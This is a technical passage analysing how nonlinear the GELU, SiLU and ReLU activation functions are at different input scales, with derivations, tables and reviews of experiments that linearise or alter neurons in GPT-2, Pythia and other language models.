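| GELU | 8.0% | 23.6% | 68.3% | 99.7% |
| SiLU | 5.0% | 14.9% | 46.2% | 90.5% |

Holzmüller and Schölpple (2025), in *Beyond ReLU*, use the same split to study very wide networks with random weights. They list the odd parts of ReLU and GELU as linear but describe SiLU's only as smooth, although it is also exactly z/2. They also point out that in a two-layer network without biases, the odd part of the network's function comes entirely from the odd part of its activation function. With ReLU, GELU or SiLU, the odd part of the network's function is therefore linear, so such a network cannot compute x³, however many neurons it has.

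### The nonlinear share at each input scale

Let the input z be Gaussian with mean zero and variance v = s², and let g be the activation function. The nonlinear share is the fraction of the output's variance that the best straight line leaves unexplained. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) calls this the fraction of variance unexplained and calculates it for whole layers. By Stein's lemma, the average of z·g(z) is v times the average of g′(z), so the slope of the best line equals the average slope of g over the inputs.

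For all three functions the average slope is ½ at every scale, because the slopes of the even part at z and −z cancel. The best line therefore explains a variance of v/4, and the even part e(z) supplies the rest:

nonlinear share = Var(e) / (v/4 + Var(e)).

For ReLU, e is |z|/2, which has variance (v/4)(1 − 2/π). Its share of the output variance is (1 − 2/π)/(2 − 2/π), or 26.7%, at every scale because v cancels.

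GELU takes more steps. Write φ for the standard normal density and r for v/(1+v).

1. By Stein's lemma, the mean of e is v times the average of φ(z), which is v/√(2π(1+v)). Its square is vr/2π.
2. Applying the lemma to e² = z·z(Φ(z) − ½)² gives v times the sum of two averages, that of (Φ(z) − ½)² and twice that of z(Φ(z) − ½)φ(z).
3. The first average is arcsin(r)/2π. This is because the average of Φ(z)² is the probability that two normal variables with correlation r are both positive, which is ¼ + arcsin(r)/2π.
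4. In the second average, multiplying by φ(z) turns the Gaussian weighting into a narrower one with variance r. Step 1 then applies again and gives r/(2π√(1+2v)).

Subtracting the squared mean leaves Var(e) = vQ/2π, where

Q = arcsin(r) + 2r/√(1+2v) − r,

so GELU's nonlinear share is Q/(π/2 + Q). The closed form for GELU's mean square that Doshi, He and Gromov (2021), in *Critical Initialization of Wide and Deep Neural Networks using Partial Jacobians*, derive for Gaussian pre-activations leads to the same Q. For SiLU, the figures below come from numerical integration.

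| Input scale s | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 26.7% | 26.7% | 26.7% | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| GELU | 1.2% | 8.8% | 17.3% | 27.7% | 29.6% |
| SiLU | 0.5% | 4.0% | 9.1% | 20.2% | 28.1% |

At small scales, the even part's share of the output variance is about 4s²/π for GELU and s²/2 for SiLU, so halving the inputs divides it by four. GELU is close to linear only well below s = 1. Its share passes ReLU's 26.7% at about s = 0.9, peaks at 29.7% near s = 1.7, and then falls back towards ReLU's value. It can exceed ReLU's because GELU's even part is a rounded version of ReLU's, |z|/2. The rounding lowers small values and leaves large ones almost unchanged, so the even part varies more. SiLU behaves much like GELU does on inputs about 1.6 times smaller.

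*Mehler's Formula, Branching Process, and Compositional Kernels of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) uses a closely related measure. It divides the squared Hermite coefficients above order 1 by the squared linear coefficient and interprets the result as the amount of nonlinearity. The more nonlinear an activation function is by this measure, the fewer layers a very wide network needs to memorise a dataset. The paper also shows that the coefficients of any activation function f can be estimated by averaging f(Z)H_k(Z) over many standard normal values Z. Replacing f(Z) with f(sZ) gives the coefficients at input scale s. For the sigmoid at s = 1, the paper puts the linear share at about 99%, so an S-shaped curve can be much closer to a straight line than GELU is at the same scale.

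### Storing one feature at a time

We can see how the curvature affects storage using a single positive feature of size 0.3 and no hidden bias. GELU roughly halves small inputs, so we set the readout to twice the transpose of the input map.

With aligned storage, the output is 2 · 0.3 · Φ(0.3) = 0.371, an error of 0.071. The loss, measured as squared error relative to the feature's squared length, is 5.6%. At 45 degrees, the two pre-activations each have size 0.212, and the curvature shifts each doubled output by 0.036, so the loss is 2.8%. This loss is the same whether the pre-activations have equal or opposite signs, because the error comes from the even part of GELU. Rotated storage is therefore better here, the reverse of the result for ReLU with nonnegative features.

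The reason is that the error in each neuron grows with the square of its pre-activation. For a feature of small size a along a unit direction u, the share lost is approximately

(2/π) a² Σᵢ uᵢ⁴.

The sum is 1 if the feature lies on one neuron and 1/n if it is spread evenly over n neurons. Spreading the feature over 100 neurons would reduce the loss from 5.6% to less than 0.1%. SiLU shows the same pattern with smaller losses, 2.2% for a feature on one neuron and 1.1% for a feature at 45 degrees.

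At size 3 the result changes, and aligned storage is clearly better on average. GELU now passes positive inputs almost unchanged, so the appropriate readout gain is 1, and aligned storage loses about 0.0002% of the squared length. At 45 degrees, the first feature produces the pre-activations (2.12, −2.12), which GELU turns into (2.09, −0.04). Because the negative entry almost disappears, the layer loses 48% of the feature's squared length, close to the 50% that ReLU would lose. The second feature, whose pre-activations are both positive, loses only 0.03%.

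### How the readout changes the reversal

The small-input example depends heavily on the gain of 2. If the feature always had size 0.3 when present, a gain of 1/Φ(0.3) = 1.62 would recover it exactly with aligned storage. But feature sizes normally vary, so no single gain is exact. Suppose the two features are equally common, never occur together and have sizes distributed uniformly between 0 and 0.3. The share of squared length that the layer loses then depends on the readout as follows.

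| Readout | Aligned storage | 45-degree storage |
|---|---|---|
| twice the transpose | 3.4% | 1.7% |
| transpose with the best common gain | 0.15% | 1.1% |
| best linear map | 0.15% | 0.08% |

Fitting the gain removes most of the loss for aligned storage, because a slightly smaller gain offsets the extra output from the curvature. It helps less for rotated storage, because the first feature's even part appears in the second feature's output, where a common gain can't cancel it. A free linear readout can cancel most of it by subtracting a multiple of the first output from the second, which restores the advantage of rotated storage.

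With a free readout, the preference changes again as the features get larger:

| Largest feature size | Aligned storage | 45-degree storage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.15% | 0.08% |
| 1 | 0.63% | 0.48% |
| 2 | 0.55% | 0.68% |
| 3 | 0.27% | 0.51% |

The crossover lies between 1 and 2. But all of these losses are below 1%, so a network with a free readout would gain little from either arrangement if it only stores features that occur one at a time. A positive hidden bias could reduce these losses by moving the neurons to the range where GELU is close to f(z) = z.

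### Features that occur together

When both features are active, rotation makes some of their contributions add up in the same neuron, which increases its pre-activation. With small inputs and a gain of 2, the squared error is proportional to the sum of the fourth powers of the pre-activations. That sum is x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ for aligned storage and x₁⁴/2 + 3x₁²x₂² + x₂⁴/2 at 45 degrees. If both features have strength a, the sums are 2a⁴ and 4a⁴, so rotation doubles the squared error.

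Averaging over two independent features with the same distribution gives a simple criterion. Rotated storage has the lower loss if

E[x⁴] > 3(E[x²])².

Gaussian features of mean zero satisfy this with equality, because every storage angle is equally good for them. For the sparse uniform features of Elhage and colleagues, the left side is p/5 and the right side is p²/3. Once these features are scaled down to small inputs, rotation is better whenever p is below 0.6. Sparsity therefore favours rotating features away from the neuron axes here, whereas with ReLU and a tied readout it increased the penalty for rotation.

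The criterion also covers signed features, because an even function produces the same error for x and −x. The criterion assumes the readout gain stays at 2. The previous table shows that fitting only the gain can restore the preference for aligned storage.

### Computing with a nearly linear function

A layer that has to compute a nonlinear function of its features needs the even part, so a small even part is a limitation and not merely a source of error. Hermite coefficients show how much of it is available at each order. For a function f with enough derivatives, repeated use of Stein's lemma gives

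c_k = s^k E[f⁽ᵏ⁾(z)] / √(k!),

where f⁽ᵏ⁾ is the k-th derivative. GELU's second derivative is (2 − z²)φ(z) and its fourth is (−z⁴ + 7z² − 4)φ(z). Averaging these over the Gaussian inputs, and dividing the squared coefficients by c₁² = s²/4, gives

c₂²/c₁² = s²(2 + s²)² / (π(1 + s²)³)
c₄²/c₁² = s⁶(4 + s²)² / (12π(1 + s²)⁵).

For ReLU, the coefficients of Ge and colleagues at these two orders give 1/π and 1/(12π), whatever the scale.

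| Squared coefficient relative to order 1 | Order 2 | Order 4 |
|---|---|---|
| GELU, s = 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.00004% |
| GELU, s = 0.3 | 9.7% | 0.021% |
| GELU, s = 0.5 | 20.6% | 0.25% |
| GELU, s = 1 | 35.8% | 2.1% |
| GELU, s = 2 | 36.7% | 3.5% |
| ReLU, any s | 31.8% | 2.65% |

At s = 0.3, GELU is about 3 times weaker than ReLU at order 2 and about 126 times weaker at order 4. The two columns add up almost exactly to the ratio of nonlinear to linear variance in the earlier table (8.8% to 91.2%), so higher orders contribute almost nothing. SiLU is even weaker at this scale, with 4.1% at order 2 and 0.002% at order 4.

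Order 4 drops quickly because its squared coefficient is proportional to s⁸ at small scales, compared with s² for the linear term. ReLU avoids this because its kink has the same shape at every scale. Smoothness also limits the higher orders. *Fast Neural Kernel Embeddings for General Activations* (2022) proves a bound on how quickly the Hermite coefficients of f(sZ) shrink as the order increases, for functions with enough well-behaved derivatives. GELU and SiLU have derivatives of every order, while ReLU's slope jumps at zero.

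These ratios matter because the tensor theorem of Ge and colleagues weights the mismatch at each order by c_k². The table extends to GELU the earlier calculation for two neurons rotated by 45 degrees, again assuming that other parts of the network can supply any linear function. It gives the share of the target's variance that the rotated neurons do not reproduce.

| Target | ReLU | GELU, s = 0.3 | GELU, s = 1 |
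|---|---|---|---|
| one output, f(x₁) + f(x₂) | 4% | 0.02% | 1.9% |
| two outputs, f(x₁) and f(x₂) | 15% | 4.4% | 15% |

With a single output, the rotation affects only orders 4 and above, so at s = 0.3 the penalty is about 200 times smaller than with ReLU. With two outputs, the rotation also affects order 2, and the penalty at the same s is only about 3.5 times smaller. At s = 1, the two-output penalty is nearly the same as ReLU's.

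Spare neurons weaken the constraint more for GELU than for ReLU. Three neurons off the axes are enough to match the quadratic terms of two features, and at s = 0.3 GELU has almost nothing beyond those terms. For n features grouped in pairs, 1.5n neurons are therefore enough to avoid the axes. Completely arbitrary directions require many more neurons, because reproducing every quadratic function with neurons that mix all the features takes n(n+1)/2 of them, or 5,050 for 100 features.

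Weak curvature should also delay learning. In the strong-noise formula for the soft committee machine, specialisation begins at α = 1/(2c₂²), which is 6.3 for ReLU. If we scale GELU's output so that its linear term equals ReLU's, the formula gives about 21 at s = 0.3, or more than three times as much data. Oostwal and colleagues didn't analyse GELU, so the GELU figure is an extrapolation of their method.

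A quadratic function can approximate a network well even when a linear function can't. With zero-mean Gaussian inputs, a quadratic explains 96.7% of the variance in a single ReLU neuron's output, and 99.98% for a GELU neuron at s = 0.3. Belrose and Rigg trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer to classify handwritten digits, and found that quadratic approximations explained over 95% of the variance in its outputs at the end of training.

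### Pre-activations that are not centred on zero

The calculations so far assume a mean of zero. Moving the mean changes the nonlinear share much more than a modest change of scale does, as the table shows for s = 0.3.

| Mean pre-activation | Slope of the best line, GELU | Nonlinear share, GELU | Nonlinear share, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.05 | 57% | over 99% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 8.8% | 26.7% |
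| 1 | 1.05 | 0.3% | under 0.01% |

Because GELU(−z) = GELU(z) − z, GELU's behaviour around input means of −1 and 1 differs only by a reflection and a linear term. The residuals from the best linear fit therefore have the same standard deviation in both cases, 0.018, and only the linear part changes. At a mean of −1, the inputs lie near GELU's minimum, where the best line is almost flat, so the output varies little and most of that variation comes from curvature.

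A neuron can thus have a high nonlinear share but a weak output. At a mean of −1, the output's standard deviation is only 0.024, compared with 0.157 at a mean of zero, so the readout would need large weights to use this curvature. Judging how much a neuron's nonlinearity matters requires both its share and the size of its contribution to the output.

### Pre-activations with heavy tails

Many features are absent most of the time, so a neuron may receive small inputs on most examples and large ones occasionally. If 90% of its pre-activations come from a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1 and 10% from one with standard deviation 1, the overall standard deviation is 0.33. GELU's nonlinear share is 10.2% for a single Gaussian with that standard deviation, but 37.8% for the mixture.

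The rare large inputs produce most of the variance, and they reach the strongly curved range. ReLU's share also rises, to 44.1%, because for any mean-zero symmetric distribution that share depends on how much the size of the input varies. The standard deviation alone is therefore a poor guide to how close a GELU neuron is to linear. When the pre-activations are noticeably non-Gaussian, averaging over their actual values gives a better answer than the Gaussian formula.

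### Networks that enlarge their input weights

Training can also change the input scale. If a task needs more curvature, the network can increase a neuron's input weights and reduce its output weights to compensate. Multiplying the input weights by 10 raises s from 0.1 to 1 and GELU's nonlinear share from 1.2% to 27.7%.

Computing an absolute value illustrates the pressure to do this. With ReLU, two neurons with weights 1 and −1 do it exactly. With GELU, two neurons with input weights k and −k and output weights 1/k give

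[GELU(kx) + GELU(−kx)] / k = x(2Φ(kx) − 1).

For x = 0.3, the result is 0.071 with k = 1 and 0.299 with k = 10. With k = 1, the network computes roughly a multiple of x², and fitting the readout can't turn this into |x| for features of varying size. To compute |x| accurately, the network must use larger input weights, which also restore a rotation penalty similar to ReLU's.

A geometric construction in Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*, requires larger weights for a similar reason. It separates samples of two classes using pairs of neurons that receive κg and −κg, where g is a linear function of the input plus a constant, so each pair's combined output reflects the size of g. The proof works with any positive κ for ReLU, but it sets a minimum for GELU and SiLU because their negative outputs could otherwise obscure the difference.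 With one pair, if |g| is at least 0.3 for one class and zero for the samples to be separated from it, a κ above about 2.3 for GELU or 3.7 for SiLU is sufficient, though smaller values might also work.

Weight decay limits the enlargement but doesn't remove it. Suppose a neuron has to supply a fixed amount of x², using input weight w and output weight a. At small scales, this amount is proportional to aw². For a fixed aw², the sum w² + a², which weight decay penalises, is smallest when w is √2 times a, so weight decay still favours a larger weight on the input side.

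Normalisation can also fix the scale directly. Doshi and colleagues study networks that apply LayerNorm, which shifts and rescales a vector to have mean zero and variance one, to the pre-activations themselves. In the limit of very wide layers with random weights, each pre-activation then has a standard normal distribution, so s = 1 and GELU's nonlinear share is 27.7%. If normalisation comes before the input weights instead, s still depends on the size of those weights. For example, 1,000 uncorrelated inputs of variance one and weights of standard deviation 0.01 give an s of about 0.32. The input scales of trained language models therefore have to be measured.

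Training can also change the nonlinear share of ReLU layers, even though ReLU has the same shape at every scale. In the digit classifier, Belrose and Rigg found that the variance unexplained by a linear approximation fell for the first few hundred steps, began to rise sharply between steps 500 and 1,000, and kept rising until about step 4,000. The variance unexplained by a quadratic approximation stayed nearly constant during the rise. The neurons' offsets, directions or output weights must have changed relative to one another, because multiplying all the input weights and biases by the same factor could not have produced this change.

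### Three nearly linear ranges

GELU and SiLU are each close to a straight line in three separate ranges:

- around zero, where the slope is ½
- far above zero, where the slope is 1
- far below zero, where the slope is 0.

GELU differs from the line f(z) = z by 0.046 at z = 2 and 0.004 at z = 3. SiLU approaches this line more slowly, differing from it by 0.14 at z = 3 and 0.03 at z = 5.

Wei and colleagues divide the inputs slightly differently, at zero and at the function's minimum, and prove bounds for each part. GELU keeps positive inputs in order and reduces them by at most half. Between its minimum and zero, it raises the input by at most about 0.58. Below the minimum, its outputs lie between −0.17 and 0. These bounds describe how far values can move and don't require the function to be nearly linear within each part.

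Neurons that stay in the same nearly linear range can be rotated into one another with little effect, as long as the biases adjust. A neuron that moves between ranges is strongly nonlinear, even if its pre-activations never fall in the curved parts. If they form three equally common narrow clusters at −3, 0 and 3, GELU's outputs are close to 0, 0 and 3. No straight line fits these values well, and the nonlinear share is 25%.

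With only two clusters of inputs, the nonlinear share can be close to zero even when the nonlinearity matters. Suppose one feature sets the neuron's input to either −3 or 3, and a second feature adds Gaussian variation with standard deviation 0.1. A line through the two clusters explains about 99.9% of the output's variance. But the second feature passes through almost unchanged when the input is near 3 and almost disappears when it is near −3, so the first feature switches the second on and off. If the network relies on the second feature, the unexplained 0.1% may matter more than the rest of the variance.

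### SiLU inside a gated layer

Small inputs don't make every layer that contains SiLU nearly linear. Many recent transformers use gated linear units, which Belrose and Rigg also analyse. Such a layer computes two sets of pre-activations, g and u, applies SiLU to g, and multiplies the results entry by entry:

hᵢ = SiLU(gᵢ)uᵢ.

When gᵢ is small, SiLU(gᵢ) is about gᵢ/2, so the neuron outputs approximately gᵢuᵢ/2, a product of two linear functions of the input. If gᵢ and uᵢ are independent Gaussian variables with mean zero, a linear function of gᵢ and uᵢ explains none of the variance of this product.

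The multiplication also distinguishes the neuron axes from other directions. If g and u both equal (x₁, x₂), the products are x₁² and x₂², apart from the factor of ½. Rotating both by 45 degrees gives (x₁ + x₂)²/2 and (x₂ − x₁)²/2, from which no linear readout can recover x₁² alone. So the small nonlinear share of SiLU applies to layers that use it as an ordinary activation function. A gated layer would still be quadratic, and would still distinguish the neuron axes, if its gate were exactly linear. Belrose and Rigg call this simpler design a bilinear layer and report that it performs about as well as layers with a nonlinear gate.

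### Comparison with the affinity score

*From Alexnet to Transformers* (Bouniot, Redko and colleagues, 2023) proposes another measure of how nonlinear an activation function is for a given set of inputs. Its affinity score is 1 if the function is linear on those inputs and approaches 0 for the most nonlinear cases. The score is based on optimal transport, which measures the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into another.

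For a single neuron, the calculation starts by shifting and stretching the inputs so that they have the same mean and variance as the outputs. One then pairs the smallest transformed input with the smallest output, the next smallest with the next, and so on. The distance W₂ is the square root of the average squared difference between the pairs, and

affinity score = 1 − W₂ / √(2 Var(output)).

If the activation function never decreases, the sorting pairs each input with its own output. The score then depends only on the nonlinear share N:

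affinity score = 1 − √(1 − √(1 − N)).

This formula matches an exact result that Bouniot and colleagues derive for ReLU with uniform inputs. If the inputs are symmetric about zero, N is 1/5, and both formulas give 0.675. For Gaussian inputs with mean zero, ReLU's score is 0.62 at every scale.

GELU is decreasing for inputs below −0.75, so the formula gives a lower bound on its affinity score, which is close to the exact score when few inputs are below that point. The bound is 0.92 at s = 0.1, 0.79 at s = 0.3 and 0.61 at s = 1. For a small nonlinear share N, the score falls by about √(N/2), so a share of only 1.2% lowers it by 0.08. The affinity score therefore makes small departures from linearity look much larger than the nonlinear share does, although both measures rank inputs in the same order for a single increasing function.

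Bouniot and colleagues argue that R², the fraction of variance that a linear fit explains, is a poor substitute for their score. The correlation between the two averaged only 0.14 across the image models they examined, and ranged from 0.85 for one family of networks to −0.48 for another. This is consistent with the single-neuron formula, because they apply both measures to whole layers. Their affine map matches the means and covariances of a layer's inputs and outputs, and the transport distance compares the two distributions without pairing each input with its own output.

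The pairing of inputs with outputs matters for the question of rotation. A function that returns −z when z is between −1 and 1, and z otherwise, is far from linear. But if z has a symmetric distribution, the outputs have the same distribution as the inputs, so the affinity score is 1. Common activation functions don't rearrange their inputs so drastically, but the nonlinear share is still the more direct measure here, because it is part of the squared error that a network would make if a linear function replaced the neuron.

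Bouniot and colleagues also tested how the score changes with the inputs, using Gaussian samples with 20 different means between −20 and 20 and standard deviations from 0.01 to 2. GELU and ReLU both reached scores close to 0 for some inputs, and GELU stayed nonlinear over a wider range of means than ReLU. This fits the results above for neurons with negative means, where ReLU is almost constant and GELU still has its shallow minimum. But if the 20 means are evenly spaced and include both ends, the closest to zero are −1.05 and 1.05, so the test provides little information about neurons with a mean of zero and a small input scale, for which GELU and SiLU differ most from ReLU.

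## Measuring how much nonlinearity trained language models use

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. In a transformer, each layer combines a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with attention, which moves information between positions in the text. Measuring how much nonlinearity the MLPs use takes four steps:

1. Run the model on ordinary text and record each neuron's pre-activations.
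2. Calculate their mean, standard deviation and tails. Skewness measures how lopsided the distribution is, and kurtosis how often extreme values occur. A Gaussian has a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 3.
3. Calculate each neuron's nonlinear share from the recorded values.
4. Replace the whole MLP with the best linear map from its inputs to its outputs, and measure how much worse the model predicts text.

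The third step should use the recorded values because a fitted Gaussian can be badly wrong. Suppose a GELU neuron detects something rare. Its pre-activations are around −1 on 98% of tokens and around 2 on the rest, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in each group. By direct calculation, its nonlinear share is 39%. A single Gaussian with the same overall mean and standard deviation (−0.94 and 0.52) would give 98%. It would also understate the nonlinear variance by a factor of eight, because it almost never gives pre-activations high enough to produce the neuron's large positive outputs.

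### Published statistics on pre-activations

No published table appears to give pre-activation means and standard deviations by layer for a GELU or SiLU language model. The nearest data are in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024), which covers two sizes of GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, all of which use GELU. The researchers calculated the mean, skewness and kurtosis of each neuron's pre-activations over 100 million tokens, and how often these were above zero. They don't list the standard deviation, and they mostly present the results as percentiles within a layer, so the input scale remains unknown.

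Gurnee and colleagues' data do show the shapes of the distributions. They were looking for "universal" neurons, which respond to the same inputs in models trained from different random starting weights. For each neuron, they found the best-correlated neuron in each of four other models, then repeated the search after randomly mixing the other models' neurons, roughly as a rotation would. They counted a neuron as universal if the mixing lowered its best correlation by more than 0.5 on average. Between 1% and 5% of neurons met this criterion.

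The other neurons usually had a skewness near 0 and a kurtosis near 3, so the Gaussian formula should work well for them given their measured means and standard deviations. The universal neurons had large weights and large negative biases. Their pre-activations were usually negative and occasionally very positive, as in the example of the rare detector. So the neurons that recur most clearly along the same axes also have the least Gaussian inputs. This fits the idea that a minority of neurons is strongly tied to the axes, but the cut-off of 0.5 is arbitrary, and the correlation doesn't show that the activation function is the cause.

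Input scale is also partly a design choice. *nGPT* (2024) describes a transformer that keeps its weight vectors and hidden vectors at length 1. The dot product of two random unit vectors with 1,024 entries has a standard deviation of about 0.03, which would give SiLU a nonlinear share of 0.05%. The design therefore multiplies SiLU's inputs by the square root of the number of entries, which raises the standard deviation to about 1 and, for Gaussian inputs, the nonlinear share to 20%.

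*IGLU* (2026) estimated that pre-activations have lighter tails in transformers than in ResNets, a family of image classifiers.

### Replacing one layer at a time

The fourth step needs a measure of how well a model predicts text. The usual one is perplexity, for which lower values are better. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct next token. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

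In the single-author preprint *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) carried out this step on six models with 162 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For each layer tested, Balogh recorded the MLP's inputs and outputs on 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, then fitted a linear map plus a constant to them using ridge regression, which is least squares with a small penalty on large weights. Balogh replaced the MLP with this map, left the rest of the model unchanged and measured perplexity on other text from the same collection. The table gives the increase in perplexity, with layers numbered from 0.

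| Model | Cheapest layer to replace | Most expensive layer to replace |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 1.6% (layer 8) | 12.3% (layer 23) |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.38% (layer 5) | 3.7% (layer 31) |
| Pythia-160M | 8.6% (layer 5) | 118% (layer 2) |
| Pythia-410M | 3.1% (layer 12) | 29% (layer 6) |
| Pythia-1B | 7.4% (layer 6) | 32% (layer 2) |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1.9% (layer 10) | 513% (layer 0) |

For the three smaller Pythia models, Balogh tested only five or six layers each, so layers with smaller or larger effects may exist. The tests on GPT-2 Medium left out layer 0. Balogh writes that every model has middle layers with effects under 4%, but in Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B the smallest effect among the tested layers was larger than that.

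GPT-2 and Pythia both use GELU, so the activation function alone doesn't explain why their results differ. Balogh suspects that the order of computation matters, because GPT-2 applies attention before the MLP in each layer, whereas Pythia computes them in parallel. No experiment in the preprint isolates the effect of this ordering.

Error in fitting the linear maps also adds to the measured degradation. Pythia-2.8B's layers have 2,560 inputs, and each map is fitted from only 10,000 tokens. By the standard formula for least squares with Gaussian inputs, the average squared error on new text would be about 34% higher than for the best possible linear map, compared with 11% for GPT-2 Medium's 1,024 inputs. This can't explain the whole difference between the two families, since Pythia-160M has only 768 inputs and is among the models that linearising degrades most.

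Fitting a new map is essential. *GatedV* (2026) reports removing SiLU from a trained model without refitting anything. The SiLU was applied to attention's value vectors, which carry information between positions, rather than inside an MLP. Perplexity rose from 19.7 to about 4,300, yet a model trained without this SiLU from the start reached 20.2. The rise therefore occurred mainly because the trained weights had adapted to SiLU, and it is little evidence of how much the task needed SiLU.

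### A limit on the penalty for rotation

The increase in loss from replacing a layer with a linear map puts an upper limit on how much that layer's neuron axes can matter to the loss, although Balogh doesn't draw this conclusion. If the MLP's neurons are rotated and given large positive biases, GELU passes their inputs through almost unchanged. With a suitable readout, the rotated layer can then closely approximate any linear map of its inputs, including Balogh's, so the best rotated layer has a loss no higher than the linear replacement's. In layer 8 of GPT-2 Medium, rotation therefore needn't raise perplexity on this text by more than about 1.6%, as long as the biases and readout can adjust.

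This limit is only an upper bound on the penalty for rotation. Rotated neurons can still compute nonlinear functions, especially if there are many of them, so the penalty may be far smaller than the penalty for removing the nonlinearity. The 513% for layer 0 of Pythia-2.8B shows that this layer has to be nonlinear, but not that its features lie on neuron axes.

The axes can still matter to training when the penalty is small. If nothing else favours one direction over another, even a small difference in loss can determine where features end up.

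### Why a small increase doesn't mean small pre-activations

Replacing a layer's MLP with a linear map can raise perplexity very little even if its neurons are strongly nonlinear. One possible reason is that the MLP's output is small compared with the residual stream it is added to, so replacing it with almost anything would do little harm. Balogh suggests this may explain the results for the middle layers. A useful control is to replace the MLP's output with its average over all tokens. If that also raises perplexity by only 2%, we can infer little about the activation function from the linear map's success.

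Another reason is that a layer adds up the outputs of thousands of neurons. For 100 GELU neurons whose pre-activations are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, standard deviation 1 and pairwise correlation 0.1, the nonlinear share works out to 27.7% for each neuron but only 6.3% for the sum of their outputs. The share falls because the linear parts of any two outputs have a correlation of 0.1, while the order-2 parts have a correlation of only 0.1², or 0.01, so the linear parts reinforce one another much more when summed.

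GELU is also close to a straight line when pre-activations are far from zero. Balogh notes this but starts the upper straight range at 1, which is too low because GELU(1) is 0.84, not close to 1. If replacing GELU with a linear function does little harm to a model's performance, that doesn't show whether its neurons stay near zero or well above or below it.

The average over tokens can hide a few large failures. Balogh measured the increase in loss (the negative log probability of the correct token) on individual tokens. At layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the median increase was 0.003, but the 95th percentile was 0.45, which lowers the correct token's probability by 36%.

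The worst 5% of tokens therefore contribute at least 0.05 × 0.45 = 0.0225 to the average increase. Balogh reports that replacing any one of layers 2 to 15 raises perplexity by at most 2.5%, or an average increase of at most 0.025. If both figures apply to the same text, these 5% of tokens account for at least 90% of the average increase. On many other tokens the two versions of the layer do almost equally well, and on some the linear map does better.

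These few tokens may fix the neuron axes. In Yamins and Nayebi's theorem, a ReLU neuron counts as used even if few inputs cross the point where its slope changes. A linear map may fit the common inputs on one side of that point and fail on the rare inputs that cross it. One could test this by checking whether the tokens with the largest increases are also those on which individual neurons leave their usual range.

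Such tokens would be hard to pick out in advance. Balogh listed 221 tokens that, on average, needed the nonlinear version of layer 12. Of the 149 that appeared in the test on other Wikipedia articles, only 47 still needed it. Whether a token needs the nonlinearity seems to depend much more on its context than on the token.

### Replacing several layers at once

Replacing layers together can raise perplexity much more than the single-layer results would predict. Replacing any one of layers 4 to 15 in GPT-2 Medium raises perplexity by at most 2.5%, and twelve increases of 2.5% would compound to 34%. When Balogh replaced all twelve together, perplexity rose by 246%. A single replacement leaves the other layers' nonlinearity intact, so it can't show how much the model depends on those layers jointly.

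Further training recovers much of the loss. Balogh replaced the layers one by one, starting in the middle, and trained the rest of the model briefly after each step. Perplexity was the same as in the original model with five layers replaced, and lower with fewer. However, the extra training alone could have lowered perplexity, because it used the same kind of text as the test.

A longer experiment controlled for this by giving an unmodified model the same amount of training. The unmodified model ended 14.8% below the original perplexity, while a version with four permanently linear layers ended 13.5% below it. This comparison suggests that removing the nonlinearity from these layers raised perplexity slightly, by about 1.5%, although Balogh argues that their MLPs were "actively harmful". A version that could mix the linear and nonlinear paths did better than both, at 17.3% below the original.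 That result supports using less nonlinearity in these layers but not removing it. Only GPT-2 Medium has been tested this way.

### Neurons that rely on negative pre-activations

Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, tested whether language models use the small negative outputs of GELU and SiLU.

They selected neurons whose pre-activations had unusually shaped distributions. For each neuron, they recorded the pre-activations on Wikipedia text, rescaled them to mean zero and variance one, and measured the Wasserstein distance, which is based on optimal transport, between their distribution and a standard Gaussian. The main experiments used the 1% of neurons in each layer with the largest distances. These neurons also tended to have very different pre-activations for similar inputs.

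The rescaling discards the original mean and standard deviation, which help determine how nonlinearly GELU acts on the inputs. Inputs clustered at 5 and 8 would give a large distance even though GELU passes them almost unchanged. The selection therefore identifies non-Gaussian neurons, which aren't necessarily strongly nonlinear.

Kong and colleagues show pre-activations for a few selected neurons in the second MLP of two models. In OPT-1.3B, which uses ReLU, most of the pre-activations form a peak below zero. In Pythia-1.4B, which uses GELU, they centre near zero, with several distinct clusters on the negative side. This difference makes sense because ReLU would erase any distinction between negative clusters. But the models also differ in other ways, and so few neurons don't give the typical input scale of either model.

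The main experiment set only the negative pre-activations of the selected neurons to zero, just before the activation function. Doing this to 2% of neurons doubled perplexity in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, while Qwen3 8B required 5%. Kong and colleagues used two controls:

- The first applied the same change to an equal number of randomly chosen neurons and had a much smaller effect.
- The second applied it to the neurons with the most Gaussian distributions, adding more until perplexity rose as much as it had with 1% of the selected neurons. This took about 20% of neurons in Qwen, 35% to 40% in Llama and 50% in Mistral.

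The two groups of neurons also affected different abilities. In one test, the model must pick the grammatical sentence from two nearly identical ones, so guessing gives 50%. Changing 1% of the selected neurons reduced Llama's accuracy from 84.4% to 55.2%, while the perplexity-matched control left it at 85.9%. On eight tests of other abilities, the control raised the error rate by about 11 percentage points on average, compared with 4 for the selected neurons. The contrast was weaker in Qwen.

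These results show that negative outputs matter, but not that the selected neurons are strongly nonlinear. A SiLU neuron whose pre-activation z stays very small computes roughly z/2. If its inputs are symmetric about zero, setting the negative ones to zero would remove half of its mean squared output, so the damage could be large even though the neuron had been almost linear.

The better evidence for curvature comes from one neuron in Pythia-1.4B. Kong and colleagues looked for pairs of similar inputs to which the neuron gave very different pre-activations. In eight of the ten most separated pairs, both pre-activations were negative. GELU turns −0.75 into −0.17 but −3 into −0.004, so its curvature lets the neuron distinguish two inputs with negative pre-activations by sending one output close to zero.

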